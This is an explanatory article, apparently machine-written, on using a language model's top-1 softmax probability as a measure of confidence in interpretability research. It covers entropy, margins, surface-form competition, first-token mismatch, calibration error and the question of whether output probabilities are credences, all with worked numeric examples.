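# Top-1 softmax probability as a measure of language model confidence in interpretability research

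## How a language model produces a top-1 probability

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. The largest of these is the top-1 probability, also known as the maximum softmax probability or MSP. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, often treat this number as the model's confidence and look for internal quantities that rise and fall with it. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project on tracking predictions from layer to layer, calls the top-1 probability the dominant measure of model confidence.

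### From the last layer to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions, while another part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. The residual stream at any depth is therefore what *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) calls a running sum of the contributions from all the parts so far. An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes for one position. The meaning of "neuron" varies more from paper to paper. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for a single entry in the hidden layer of an MLP.

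After the last layer the residual stream holds a final vector x, with 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability papers still use heavily. A normalisation step comes first:

LN(x) = γ · (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the entries of x, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are vectors of learned numbers that rescale and shift each entry. Many newer models skip the subtraction of the mean but keep the rescaling. The result hardly depends on the overall length of x, so it stays almost the same if every entry doubles. Some neurons raise or lower the scale of all the logits at once through their effect on this step.

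The unembedding matrix W then turns the normalised vector into one score per token in the vocabulary:

z = W · LN(x)

Each row of W corresponds to one token, and that token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. In GPT-2, this turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Rathi reports that the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, has 151,936 entries.

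Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax exponentiates them and divides by their sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the top-1 probability is 0.867.

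Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. Logits of 105, 103 and 101 give the same top-1 probability as logits of 5, 3 and 1, 0.867, because the factor exp(100) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Only differences between logits matter, so a raw logit of 5 is high or low only relative to the others.

Multiplying the logits by a constant does change the probabilities. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on language models for time series, writes the readout as softmax(Wh/τ), where h is the hidden state and τ the temperature. With τ = 2, the example logits become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The top-1 probability drops by about 0.2, although the ranking and the predicted token stay the same.

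Changing the temperature never reorders the tokens within one distribution, but it can reorder questions by their top-1 probability, which papers sometimes overlook. Suppose one four-option question has probabilities 0.52, 0.46, 0.01 and 0.01, and another has 0.49, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17. Halving the temperature squares every probability and renormalises, which raises the first question's top-1 probability from 0.52 to 0.56 and the second's from 0.49 to 0.73, so the second question now ranks higher. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) rescale their four-option confidences by a temperature and state that this preserves their rank order, and therefore AUROC, the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This is exactly true with two options but only an approximation with four, probably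 a good one when the rescaling is mild.

### Margin, log-odds and entropy

The top-1 probability describes only the peak of the distribution. Three other summaries come up constantly beside it.

The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses the term this way, but Kumaran and colleagues use "confidence margin" for the gap between a model's best answer option and its option to abstain.

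The log-odds of the top token are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the top-1 probability. This equals the top logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits, which is 5 − log(22.8) = 1.87 in the example. Log-odds have no upper bound. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the probability and 2.3 to the log-odds.

Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

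Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which give it in bits. One bit is 0.69 nats.

| Distribution | Top-1 | Margin | Log-odds | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 5, 3, 1 | 0.867 | 0.750 | 1.87 | 0.44 |
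| The same logits halved | 0.665 | 0.421 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 against one rival at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 against fifty rivals at 0.01 each | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0 | 2.65 |

Halving the logits flattens the distribution, and all four measures reflect this. Two of the distributions have a top-1 probability of 0.5. One splits the probability evenly between two tokens, while the other has one likely token and many unlikely alternatives, and its entropy is nearly four times as high. Log-odds is the same for both because it depends only on top-1 probability. An activation that tracks the number of plausible alternatives might therefore correlate well with entropy but poorly with top-1 probability, so a paper that switches from one measure to the other partway through changes the question it is studying.

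### Which position, and a softmax over which tokens

A transformer produces a probability distribution at every token position. A sixty-token question with a ten-token answer therefore has dozens of top-1 probabilities, and researchers have to choose which to use as the measure of confidence.

Many studies take their measurements at the last position of the prompt, before the model generates any output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons for this choice. The state there can draw on the entire prompt. A single linear map turns its final normalised form into the logits of the first answer token. The model has also not yet received any of its own output as input, so what it computed about the question isn't mixed with the effects of an answer it has already begun. *Causal Tongue-Tie* also takes its Yes and No probabilities and its activations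 from that position.

The token at that position depends on the kind of model. Developers train a base model only to predict text, and its prompt ends with the last token the researcher typed. A chat model is also trained to follow instructions, and its prompts include added formatting, so the last token is often a marker that opens the model's turn. The softmax calculation is the same for both, and Kissling and colleagues apply the same confidence formulas to all the base and instruction-tuned models they tested.

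Other studies average over the answer. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) measures confidence both by the entropy at the last prompt token and by the mean log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* calculates that a mean log-probability of −0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 per token. Over a twenty-token answer, the same mean implies a probability of 0.37 for the whole answer. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* instead uses every position after the sixth in running text, and *Lapras* defines the point of commitment as the first answer token whose top-1 probability reaches 0.95.

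Under greedy decoding, the model always emits the most probable token, so the emitted token's probability is the top-1 probability. When the model samples instead, it sometimes emits a token whose probability is lower than the top-1 probability.

The top-1 probability also depends on which tokens the softmax sums over. Suppose a multiple-choice prompt ends in "Answer:" and the next-token distribution gives A 0.30, B 0.10, C 0.05 and D 0.05, with the remaining 0.50 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. A has a probability of 0.30 over the full vocabulary, but 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 if the softmax is restricted to the four letters. The restricted figure is the probability that the next token is "A" given that it is one of the four letters, so it does not measure how likely the model is to produce one of those letters. A model that put 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on the letters and 0.90 elsewhere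 would also have a restricted probability of 0.60 for A.

Some of the probability assigned to other tokens may belong to the same answer in another form. Tokenisers commonly treat a digit or letter with a space in front of it as a different token from the same character without the space. Kumaran and colleagues read confidence from the answer tokens 1 to 4 directly after "Answer:". They therefore also matched the versions with a leading space where the interface returned them. When they added abstention as an option, the answer set grew to five tokens, so the sum for the same question included a different set of alternatives.

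Kissling and colleagues use a measure further removed from the next-token distribution. They write out a full sentence for each candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and run a softmax over these totals. Two sentences with totals of −20 and −22 would receive 0.88 and 0.12, although the model gives each sentence a probability of about two in a billion or less. Because the probabilities of the K candidates add to one, the largest cannot fall below 1/K. This minimum is 0.25 for four candidates and 0.017 for the sixty that some of their relations have, so a confidence of 0.3 is close to the minimum with four candidates but far above it with sixty.

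### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs a model with public weights can read every logit and activation. Commercial interfaces return much less, and for the newest models they sometimes return no logits or activations at all. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states in its 3 September entry that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. Under the general rule in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

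Users have reported that access does not always follow this rule. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user got the twenty most likely tokens at each step from GPT-5.4 but reported that a request to GPT-5.4-mini failed with reasoning turned off. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted log-probabilities as a cheap confidence signal for classification labels reported that the list was empty whenever the request also required a fixed output format. These are single users' reports, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since.

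A list of the twenty most probable tokens, when available, is enough to calculate the top-1 probability, the margin and the log-odds, but not always the entropy. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the list covers 0.69 of the probability and omits the remaining 0.31.

None of this provides activations, so the studies discussed here use open models to collect internal data. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models, but they ran their steering experiment, which adds vectors to the residual stream, on Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public.

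### The typical study

In the simplest research design, the researcher runs text through a model and records the top-1 probability and the activation of every unit of interest at many token positions. A unit may be an MLP neuron, a coordinate of the residual stream, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions. For each unit, the researcher computes the correlation between its activation and the top-1 probability over all positions. The researcher then gives the unit with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, a name like "confidence neuron".

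Even GPT-2 Small, a very small model by present standards, has 36,864 MLP neurons, with 3,072 in each of its twelve layers. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) recorded the model over 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and sorted the neurons of its last MLP into groups by their firing patterns.

Published work mostly uses variations of this method. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) follows it closely but correlates activations with whether the model answered trivia questions correctly, and suggests interpreting the units with significant correlations as "uncertainty neurons". Correctness is a different target from top-1 probability, since a model can assign 0.95 to a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) counts the active neurons in each chunk of output and correlates the count with entropy and with self-certainty, a related score. *Are LLM Uncertainty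 and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) measures uncertainty from the distribution over answer tokens in multiple-choice questions, then looks for sparse-autoencoder features that respond to uncertainty, to error or to both.

A researcher can train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from a whole activation vector h, instead of testing units one at a time. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where the weights w and the offset b are fitted to examples. For a yes-or-no target such as correctness, a logistic function turns the result into a probability. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* uses probes on activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the model will get an arithmetic problem right. On numeric problems, the probes reached a cross-validated AUROC of 0.93 from the residual stream and 0.92 from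 MLP activations.

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 between maximum softmax probability and four scores built from activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The top-1 probability over the full vocabulary is a fixed function of the final residual vector, given by the three formulas above, so some activations near the output must encode it whether or not the network represents confidence separately. High correlations like these are therefore not enough to show that the network has a separate representation of confidence.

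## What the top-1 probability is a probability of

The top-1 probability is the chance that a model sampling at a temperature of one will emit its most likely token next. Calling it confidence assumes it is also the chance that an answer is right or an event will happen. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that this assumption usually fails, because people now use language models for several tasks and each task has a different ideal output distribution.

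### Text, predictions and events

Wagner and Abend distinguish three tasks. In distribution estimation, the model's probabilities should match how often each continuation occurs in its training text. In response prediction, the model should return the single best answer. In target distribution estimation, its probabilities should match those of something other than the training text, such as events in the world.

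Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and people who write about it mention every heads but only half of the tails. For every hundred tosses they report 70 heads and 15 tails, so "heads" makes up 70/85 ≈ 0.82 of the reports. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so the ideal base model gives "heads" a probability of about 0.82.

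Suppose a user asks a model to predict an unseen toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and cares only about accuracy. A model that answers "heads" with probability q has an expected accuracy of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. Matching the coin with q = 0.7 gives an accuracy of 0.58, while answering "heads" every time gives 0.70. The ideal model therefore has a top-1 probability of 1, even though it will be wrong on about three tosses in ten.

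A user who wants to know the coin's bias needs the number 0.7. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write that number out, which they call second-order prediction. Even then, the top-1 probability is a different quantity from the written number, since a model that writes "70%" without any close alternative has a top-1 probability near 1 at that token.

| Task | Ideal output | Top-1 probability |
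|---|---|---|
| Continue text about the coin | "heads" as often as writers report it | 0.82 |
| Predict the next toss | "heads" every time | 1.00 |
| Report the coin's bias | "70%" | near 1, for the token "70%" |

Real chat models fall somewhere between these ideals. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, and add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. If the penalty has weight β, the best output distribution has a standard form:

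q(y) ∝ q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here q₀ is the earlier model's probability for response y, and r is the expected reward for y. If q₀ is the base model's probability of 0.82 for "heads" and a correct call earns a reward of 1, then r is 0.7 for "heads" and 0.3 for "tails". The probability of "heads" rises to 0.87 with β = 1 and to 0.996 with β = 0.1. The coin is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from β, which is a training setting.

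The wording of the prompt can also change the task. Wagner and Abend compare the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to follow. If "are" is the most common continuation, its probability should match how often it follows the fragment in text when the prompt is the fragment alone, but should be close to 1 when the prompt is the question. A study that pools top-1 probabilities from running text and from question prompts therefore mixes two quantities.

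Many calibration studies find that chat models' output probabilities are higher than their accuracy, and usually call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend call that reading a "category error", since a model trained to give its best guess should concentrate its probability on that guess. This gap alone is weak evidence for their account, because its direction is also predicted by ordinary overfitting, in which a model assigns too much probability to patterns in its training data.

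### When answer probabilities track correctness

The best reply to Wagner and Abend starts from their concession that text frequencies match event frequencies when the text reports events fully and faithfully. Exam papers with answer keys come close to meeting that condition. Suppose a base model cannot tell a thousand four-option questions apart, and the answer is A in 700 of them. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 on each question. That is also the chance that A is correct, so estimating the probability that A comes next in the text is the same task here as estimating the probability that A is correct.

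For chat models the reply is weaker but still useful. With two possible answers, and a probability p that the favoured one is correct, the formula for reward training gives

log-odds of the favoured answer = earlier log-odds + (2p − 1)/β

The right-hand side grows with p unless the earlier log-odds offset the increase. Training inflates top-1 probabilities, but they still tend to be higher for questions with better-supported answers. This ranking disappears only if training pushes every answer's probability to 1. The top-1 probability can therefore still be used to sort answers from more to less reliable, but this doesn't justify reading 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

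The preprint *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) reports results that fit this division. A model's probabilities for candidate phrases held information that was missing from the probabilities it wrote out as numbers. Dixon gave the model 200 short market commentaries and four possible labels, including "Unsure". Labels chosen from the phrase probabilities agreed with a manually audited reference 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for labels chosen from the written probabilities.

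Dixon also ran simulations in which the exact probability of each state was known. The entropy of the raw word probabilities correlated at about −0.001 with the entropy of the true probabilities. After Dixon fitted a correction on separate examples, the correlation was 0.74. The word probabilities therefore contained information about the states, even though their raw entropy did not track how uncertain the states were. The experiments used two small OpenAI models and a narrow set of tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and tasks.

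When Balogh recorded GPT-2 Small on running text from Wikipedia, most positions had no question to answer, and the only correct token was the one the writer happened to choose. A top-1 probability of 0.9 after "in accordance" mostly reflects how regularly "with" follows that phrase.

### One answer, many wordings

Even when there is a question, the softmax assigns probability to strings, and several strings can express the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) named this problem. In its main example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The best of the listed options is "Whirlpool bath", but a language model also gives probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, and this leaves less probability for "Whirlpool bath".

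Suppose a model answers a question about the most populous country in North America with these probabilities, treating each answer as one token for simplicity:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.40 |
| USA | 0.30 |
| America | 0.19 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.01 |
| Canada | 0.10 |

The top-1 probability is 0.40, although the model puts a total of 0.90 on different names for the United States. Suppose the model gives "Ottawa" 0.60 and "Toronto" 0.40 when asked for the capital of Canada. Top-1 probability then ranks the model as more confident in Ottawa than in the United States (0.60 against 0.40), but adding up the wordings of each answer reverses the order (0.60 against 0.90). An activation that tracked confidence in the answer, regardless of wording, would correlate poorly with top-1 probability across questions like these.

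Competition can also change which answer a model picks on a multiple-choice test. If the only options are "USA" and "Canada", the model above picks "USA", with probability 0.30 against 0.10. If the first option is "U.S. of A." instead, it picks "Canada", with probability 0.10 against 0.01. Holtzman and colleagues describe GPT-3 making the same switch.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the amount of competition. For each listed option ℓ, let G be the set of all strings with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. Then

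competition = Σ over options of [P(G) − P(ℓ)]

With "USA" and "Canada" as the options, this is (0.90 − 0.30) + (0.10 − 0.10) = 0.60. The paper also notes that competition cannot affect the chosen option when the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the best two. Even if all the outside probability belonged to the second option, the first would still have more. Accuracy is then unaffected, but confidence can still be underestimated. If the best option has 0.50, the next has 0.30 and unlisted strings have 0.15, the choice cannot change, but the best answer's true total could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.65.

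Holtzman and colleagues' own remedy divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic prompt)

A rare wording has a low probability in both parts of the ratio, so its rarity largely cancels. On the largest GPT-3 model, scoring answers this way raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. The scores help to choose an answer, but they can exceed 1 because they are ratios, so they cannot replace the top-1 probability as a measure of confidence.

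Another approach adds up the probabilities of all strings that share a meaning, as semantic entropy does. Wagner and Abend point out that the grouping is not always obvious, since "probably heads" does not clearly belong with "heads". But grouping helps separate a change in meaning from a change in wording. In Dixon's example, one prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. A rewording with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes and the highest probability falls from 0.45 to 0.40, but the combined probability of an urgent response is 0.60 both times.

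### The first token and the answer that follows

Asking for a letter removes most of this competition, since "A" has few synonyms. It creates a different problem in chat models, which often begin with something other than the letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the answer the model went on to write. They tested six chat models and used a trained classifier to read the choice from each written answer. These are their results on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, with an instruction to give only a single letter:

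| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For the smallest Llama model, first-token probability picked a different answer on about half the questions. Mixtral's two accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, but the answers still disagree on 9% of questions. The Mixtral result matters more for confidence studies because it shows that similar accuracy can hide disagreements on individual questions, and a correlation between activations and confidence is computed from those questions.

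Mismatch was higher still on opinion questions, reaching 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. Refusals explained part of it, because a model that declines to answer still has a most probable letter at the first position. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the line "Answer: C", C was the most probable first letter about 85% of the time in Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, so a high probability on C in that condition mostly reflected the example in the prompt.

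*Look at the Text* (2024) altered the prompts in various ways and found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers. The two were about equally robust only for Mistral, the one model tested where they matched. These models are old, and mismatch between the two kinds of answer fell sharply with size within the Llama family, so newer models may do better on a simple letter prompt.

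The same difficulty is worse for free-form answers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models start their answers with each of their 20 top-ranked first tokens in turn, then graded the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base version of Gemma 4 31B got 70.0% right when it started with its top-ranked token and 55.3% when it started with its twentieth, so its first-token probabilities carried some information about correctness. The chat version gave its top-ranked token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 0.0000003, yet its accuracy was nearly the same whichever token it started with. Its top-1 probability of 0.995 described how it tends to start a solution, not how likely the solution was to be correct.

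Measuring at a later token helps only partly. If a model has written "The answer is C because", the probability of a later "C" depends on that earlier answer. It will probably be high even if "C" and another answer were about equally probable at first.

### Ignorance, chance and open questions

A top-1 probability of 0.5 can arise because the event is random, as with a fair coin, because the model lacks relevant information, or because the text has many good continuations, as after "My favourite colour is". Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlap or randomness in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about open-ended text counts as aleatoric, since learning more facts would not help the model predict which colour the writer prefers.

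The top-1 probability can also reflect disagreement between writers. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that, when asked the shape of the Earth, answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%, matching a survey of American adults. Its top-1 probability of 0.8 would be a good estimate of how often people say "round", but not of the probability that the Earth is round.

A single softmax cannot separate ignorance from randomness, but several models can do so in principle. Train M models on the same data from different random starts and average their output distributions. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

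H(average) = average of the M entropies + disagreement

Suppose two models each give a coin a 0.5 probability of heads. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does their average, so disagreement is zero. If one model instead gives heads 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average still has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.06. The remaining 0.63 nats are disagreement, which researchers take as a sign of ignorance. The top-1 probability of the averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases.

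In image classification, top-1 probability nevertheless partly reflects what a network doesn't know. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, tested how well it separates images like the training data from unfamiliar kinds of images, such as clothes shown to a network trained on digits. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 across datasets, where 0.5 is chance, and methods designed for the task typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

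Pearce and colleagues trace this to two habits of trained networks. The final layer spaces the classes evenly, which leaves a large low-confidence region between them. Earlier layers also respond mainly to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image has few of these features or has them in odd combinations, so it produces a final vector that is shorter, or that points away from every class. The logit for class i is

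‖w‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ

where w is the class's weight vector, z is the final activation vector and θ is the angle between them. A shorter z shrinks all the logits together, just as a higher temperature does, and so lowers the top-1 probability.

The method still failed fairly often. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on one of five image sets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. Entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar images with a mean AUROC of 0.884. They attributed 0.074 of the shortfall from a perfect 1 to unfamiliar images that had the same final activations as familiar ones, which no score computed from those activations could detect. They attributed the other 0.042 to unfamiliar images in high-confidence regions and to ambiguity in the training classes. Networks pre-trained on a large image collection did much better, with a mean AUROC of 0.99 for top-1 probability on a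 separate group of image sets.

We have good reasons not to apply this result to language models. Pearce and colleagues chose datasets with little aleatoric uncertainty, so low confidence usually meant an unfamiliar input. In ordinary text, top-1 probability is often low even on familiar material because many words could come next. The final normalisation in a transformer also largely removes the length of the vector, so unfamiliar text would have to lower the logits by some means other than producing a shorter vector.

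Dixon partly remedies this by including "insufficient information" among the possible states, which distinguishes a near tie between two diagnoses from a record that supports neither. This only works if the model chooses that option when the record is insufficient.

### Numbers fixed by the prompt

If the prompt states the odds, lack of knowledge doesn't explain a wrong probability. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) uses prompts of this kind. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the colour of the marble he takes. The correct probability for "red" is 99/197, or about 0.50, but GPT-4o gave it 0.997.

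They built about 165,000 marble problems, 33,600 word problems with other pairs of options, and 4,500 problems that ask for a number drawn evenly from a stated range. They ran twelve models and, for each option, added the probabilities of its versions with and without a capital letter or a leading space. They also instructed the chat models to match their outputs to the numbers in the prompt.

Chat models nearly always did better than base models at keeping probability on the valid options. On the marble problems, Gemma 2 27B put 0.54 of its probability there as a base model and almost all of it as a chat model. How they divided it between the options was another matter. Lovering and colleagues score this with a distance from the correct distribution, and for two options that share all the probability the distance equals √2 times the error in either one. The last column below converts the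 marble scores on that basis:

| Rule or model | Distance, marbles | Distance, word problems | Average error, marbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 on the more numerous option | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Always 1.0 on the more numerous option | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

GPT-3.5 was the best model on the marbles, but its distribution was still twice as far from the correct one as that of a rule that considers only which number is larger. No model beat the cruder rule on the word problems. The models usually erred by putting too much probability on one option. The chat versions had lower entropy than the base versions, by an average of 0.50 bits on the marbles, 0.36 on the word problems and 1.19 on the number ranges.

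The errors followed patterns unrelated to the odds. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first option in the prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. The colour words also mattered. When "white" came first, GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the more numerous colour, but when "white" came second, it tended to choose the first colour regardless of the numbers. With purple first and white second, the model put most of its probability on purple in all 100 number combinations, including the half in which white marbles outnumbered purple ones.

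Lovering and colleagues also compared the errors with how common each number is in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens that they used as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data. For base models on the marble problems, errors tended to be larger when the two numbers differed more in frequency, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. Most of the larger chat models showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.61 for GPT-4o-mini, but Llama 3.1 8B still had a correlation of 0.57 after instruction tuning.

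Wagner and Abend's distinction explains some of this. A model that treats the marble question as a request for a prediction should put nearly all its probability on red, even if red has a majority of only one marble. The distinction doesn't explain a preference for purple when most of the marbles are white, which is wrong both as a prediction and as an estimate of the odds. All the models in the study are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but the general problem persisted in 2025. Wagner and Abend cite work from that year by Gupta and colleagues, who found that models generally favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

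### Is it a degree of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A person with a credence of 0.7 in rain is fairly sure that it will rain and acts accordingly, for example by taking an umbrella or by accepting some bets and refusing others. Calling top-1 probability "confidence" suggests that it is something similar in a language model.

The case in favour is that a model's confidence plays some of the same roles as a credence. Credences respond to evidence, and so do estimates based on a model's output probabilities. When Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one, the estimates moved in the correct direction in 95.8% of trials for one model and 100% for the other. Credences also guide action, and Kumaran and colleagues report that models' confidence affects whether they abstain from answering. If credence is defined entirely by such roles, a number can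 be a credence even if it comes from a softmax.

A credence, however, is an attitude to a claim, and a claim stays the same when its wording changes. Token probabilities belong to strings, so "USA" and "United States" have different ones. Dixon grouped phrases by meaning and applied a correction, but the estimates still depended on the order of the prompt. They stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% and 100% of cases for the two models under paraphrase, but in only 70.8% and 81.3% when the evidence came before the definitions. People also answer differently when a question is reworded, so these results are stronger evidence that the measurement is unreliable than that there is no credence to measure. Dixon does not claim to have measured a model's "true belief".

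Wagner and Abend treat the output as an action. They imagine an agent that has beliefs about the world and a goal that determines how it turns those beliefs into words. Its output probability is an average over possible goals f:

P(answer) = Σ P(f | prompt) · P(f produces the answer, given the beliefs)

Suppose the agent's credence in heads is 0.7. With probability 0.6 it aims for accuracy and answers "heads", and with probability 0.4 it matches its credence, answering "heads" 70% of the time. Its output probability for "heads" is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. An agent with a credence of 0.88 that always matches its credence would have the same output probability.

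People's bets pose the same problem, because they depend on what people want as well as on what they believe. Experimenters handle this by varying the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed. Interpretability researchers can similarly keep the facts in a prompt fixed and change only the task, for example from continuing a passage to answering a question about it. If an activation rises with the top-1 probability under that change, it tracks how the model responds to the task, since the evidence for the answer is the same in both prompts.

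## How calibration is measured and what training does to it

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A perfectly calibrated model should get about 80 of 100 answers right when its confidence in each is 0.8. Confidence is continuous, so few answers share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

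### Expected calibration error

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher divides the range of confidence into bins and finds the accuracy and the mean confidence of the answers in each bin. ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 200 questions with these results:

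| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 31 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.109, so confidence differs from accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average. A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, plots accuracy against mean confidence. The curve lies on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

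ECE ignores the direction of each gap. This model is overconfident in the three upper bins and underconfident in the lowest, and both kinds of error raise its ECE. Readers therefore cannot tell from ECE alone whether a model's confidence is too high or too low.

### How bins and sample size change the number

With one bin for all 200 answers, the ECE would be 0.097, the difference between a mean confidence of 0.767 and an accuracy of 0.67. The underconfidence in the lowest bin would cancel some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

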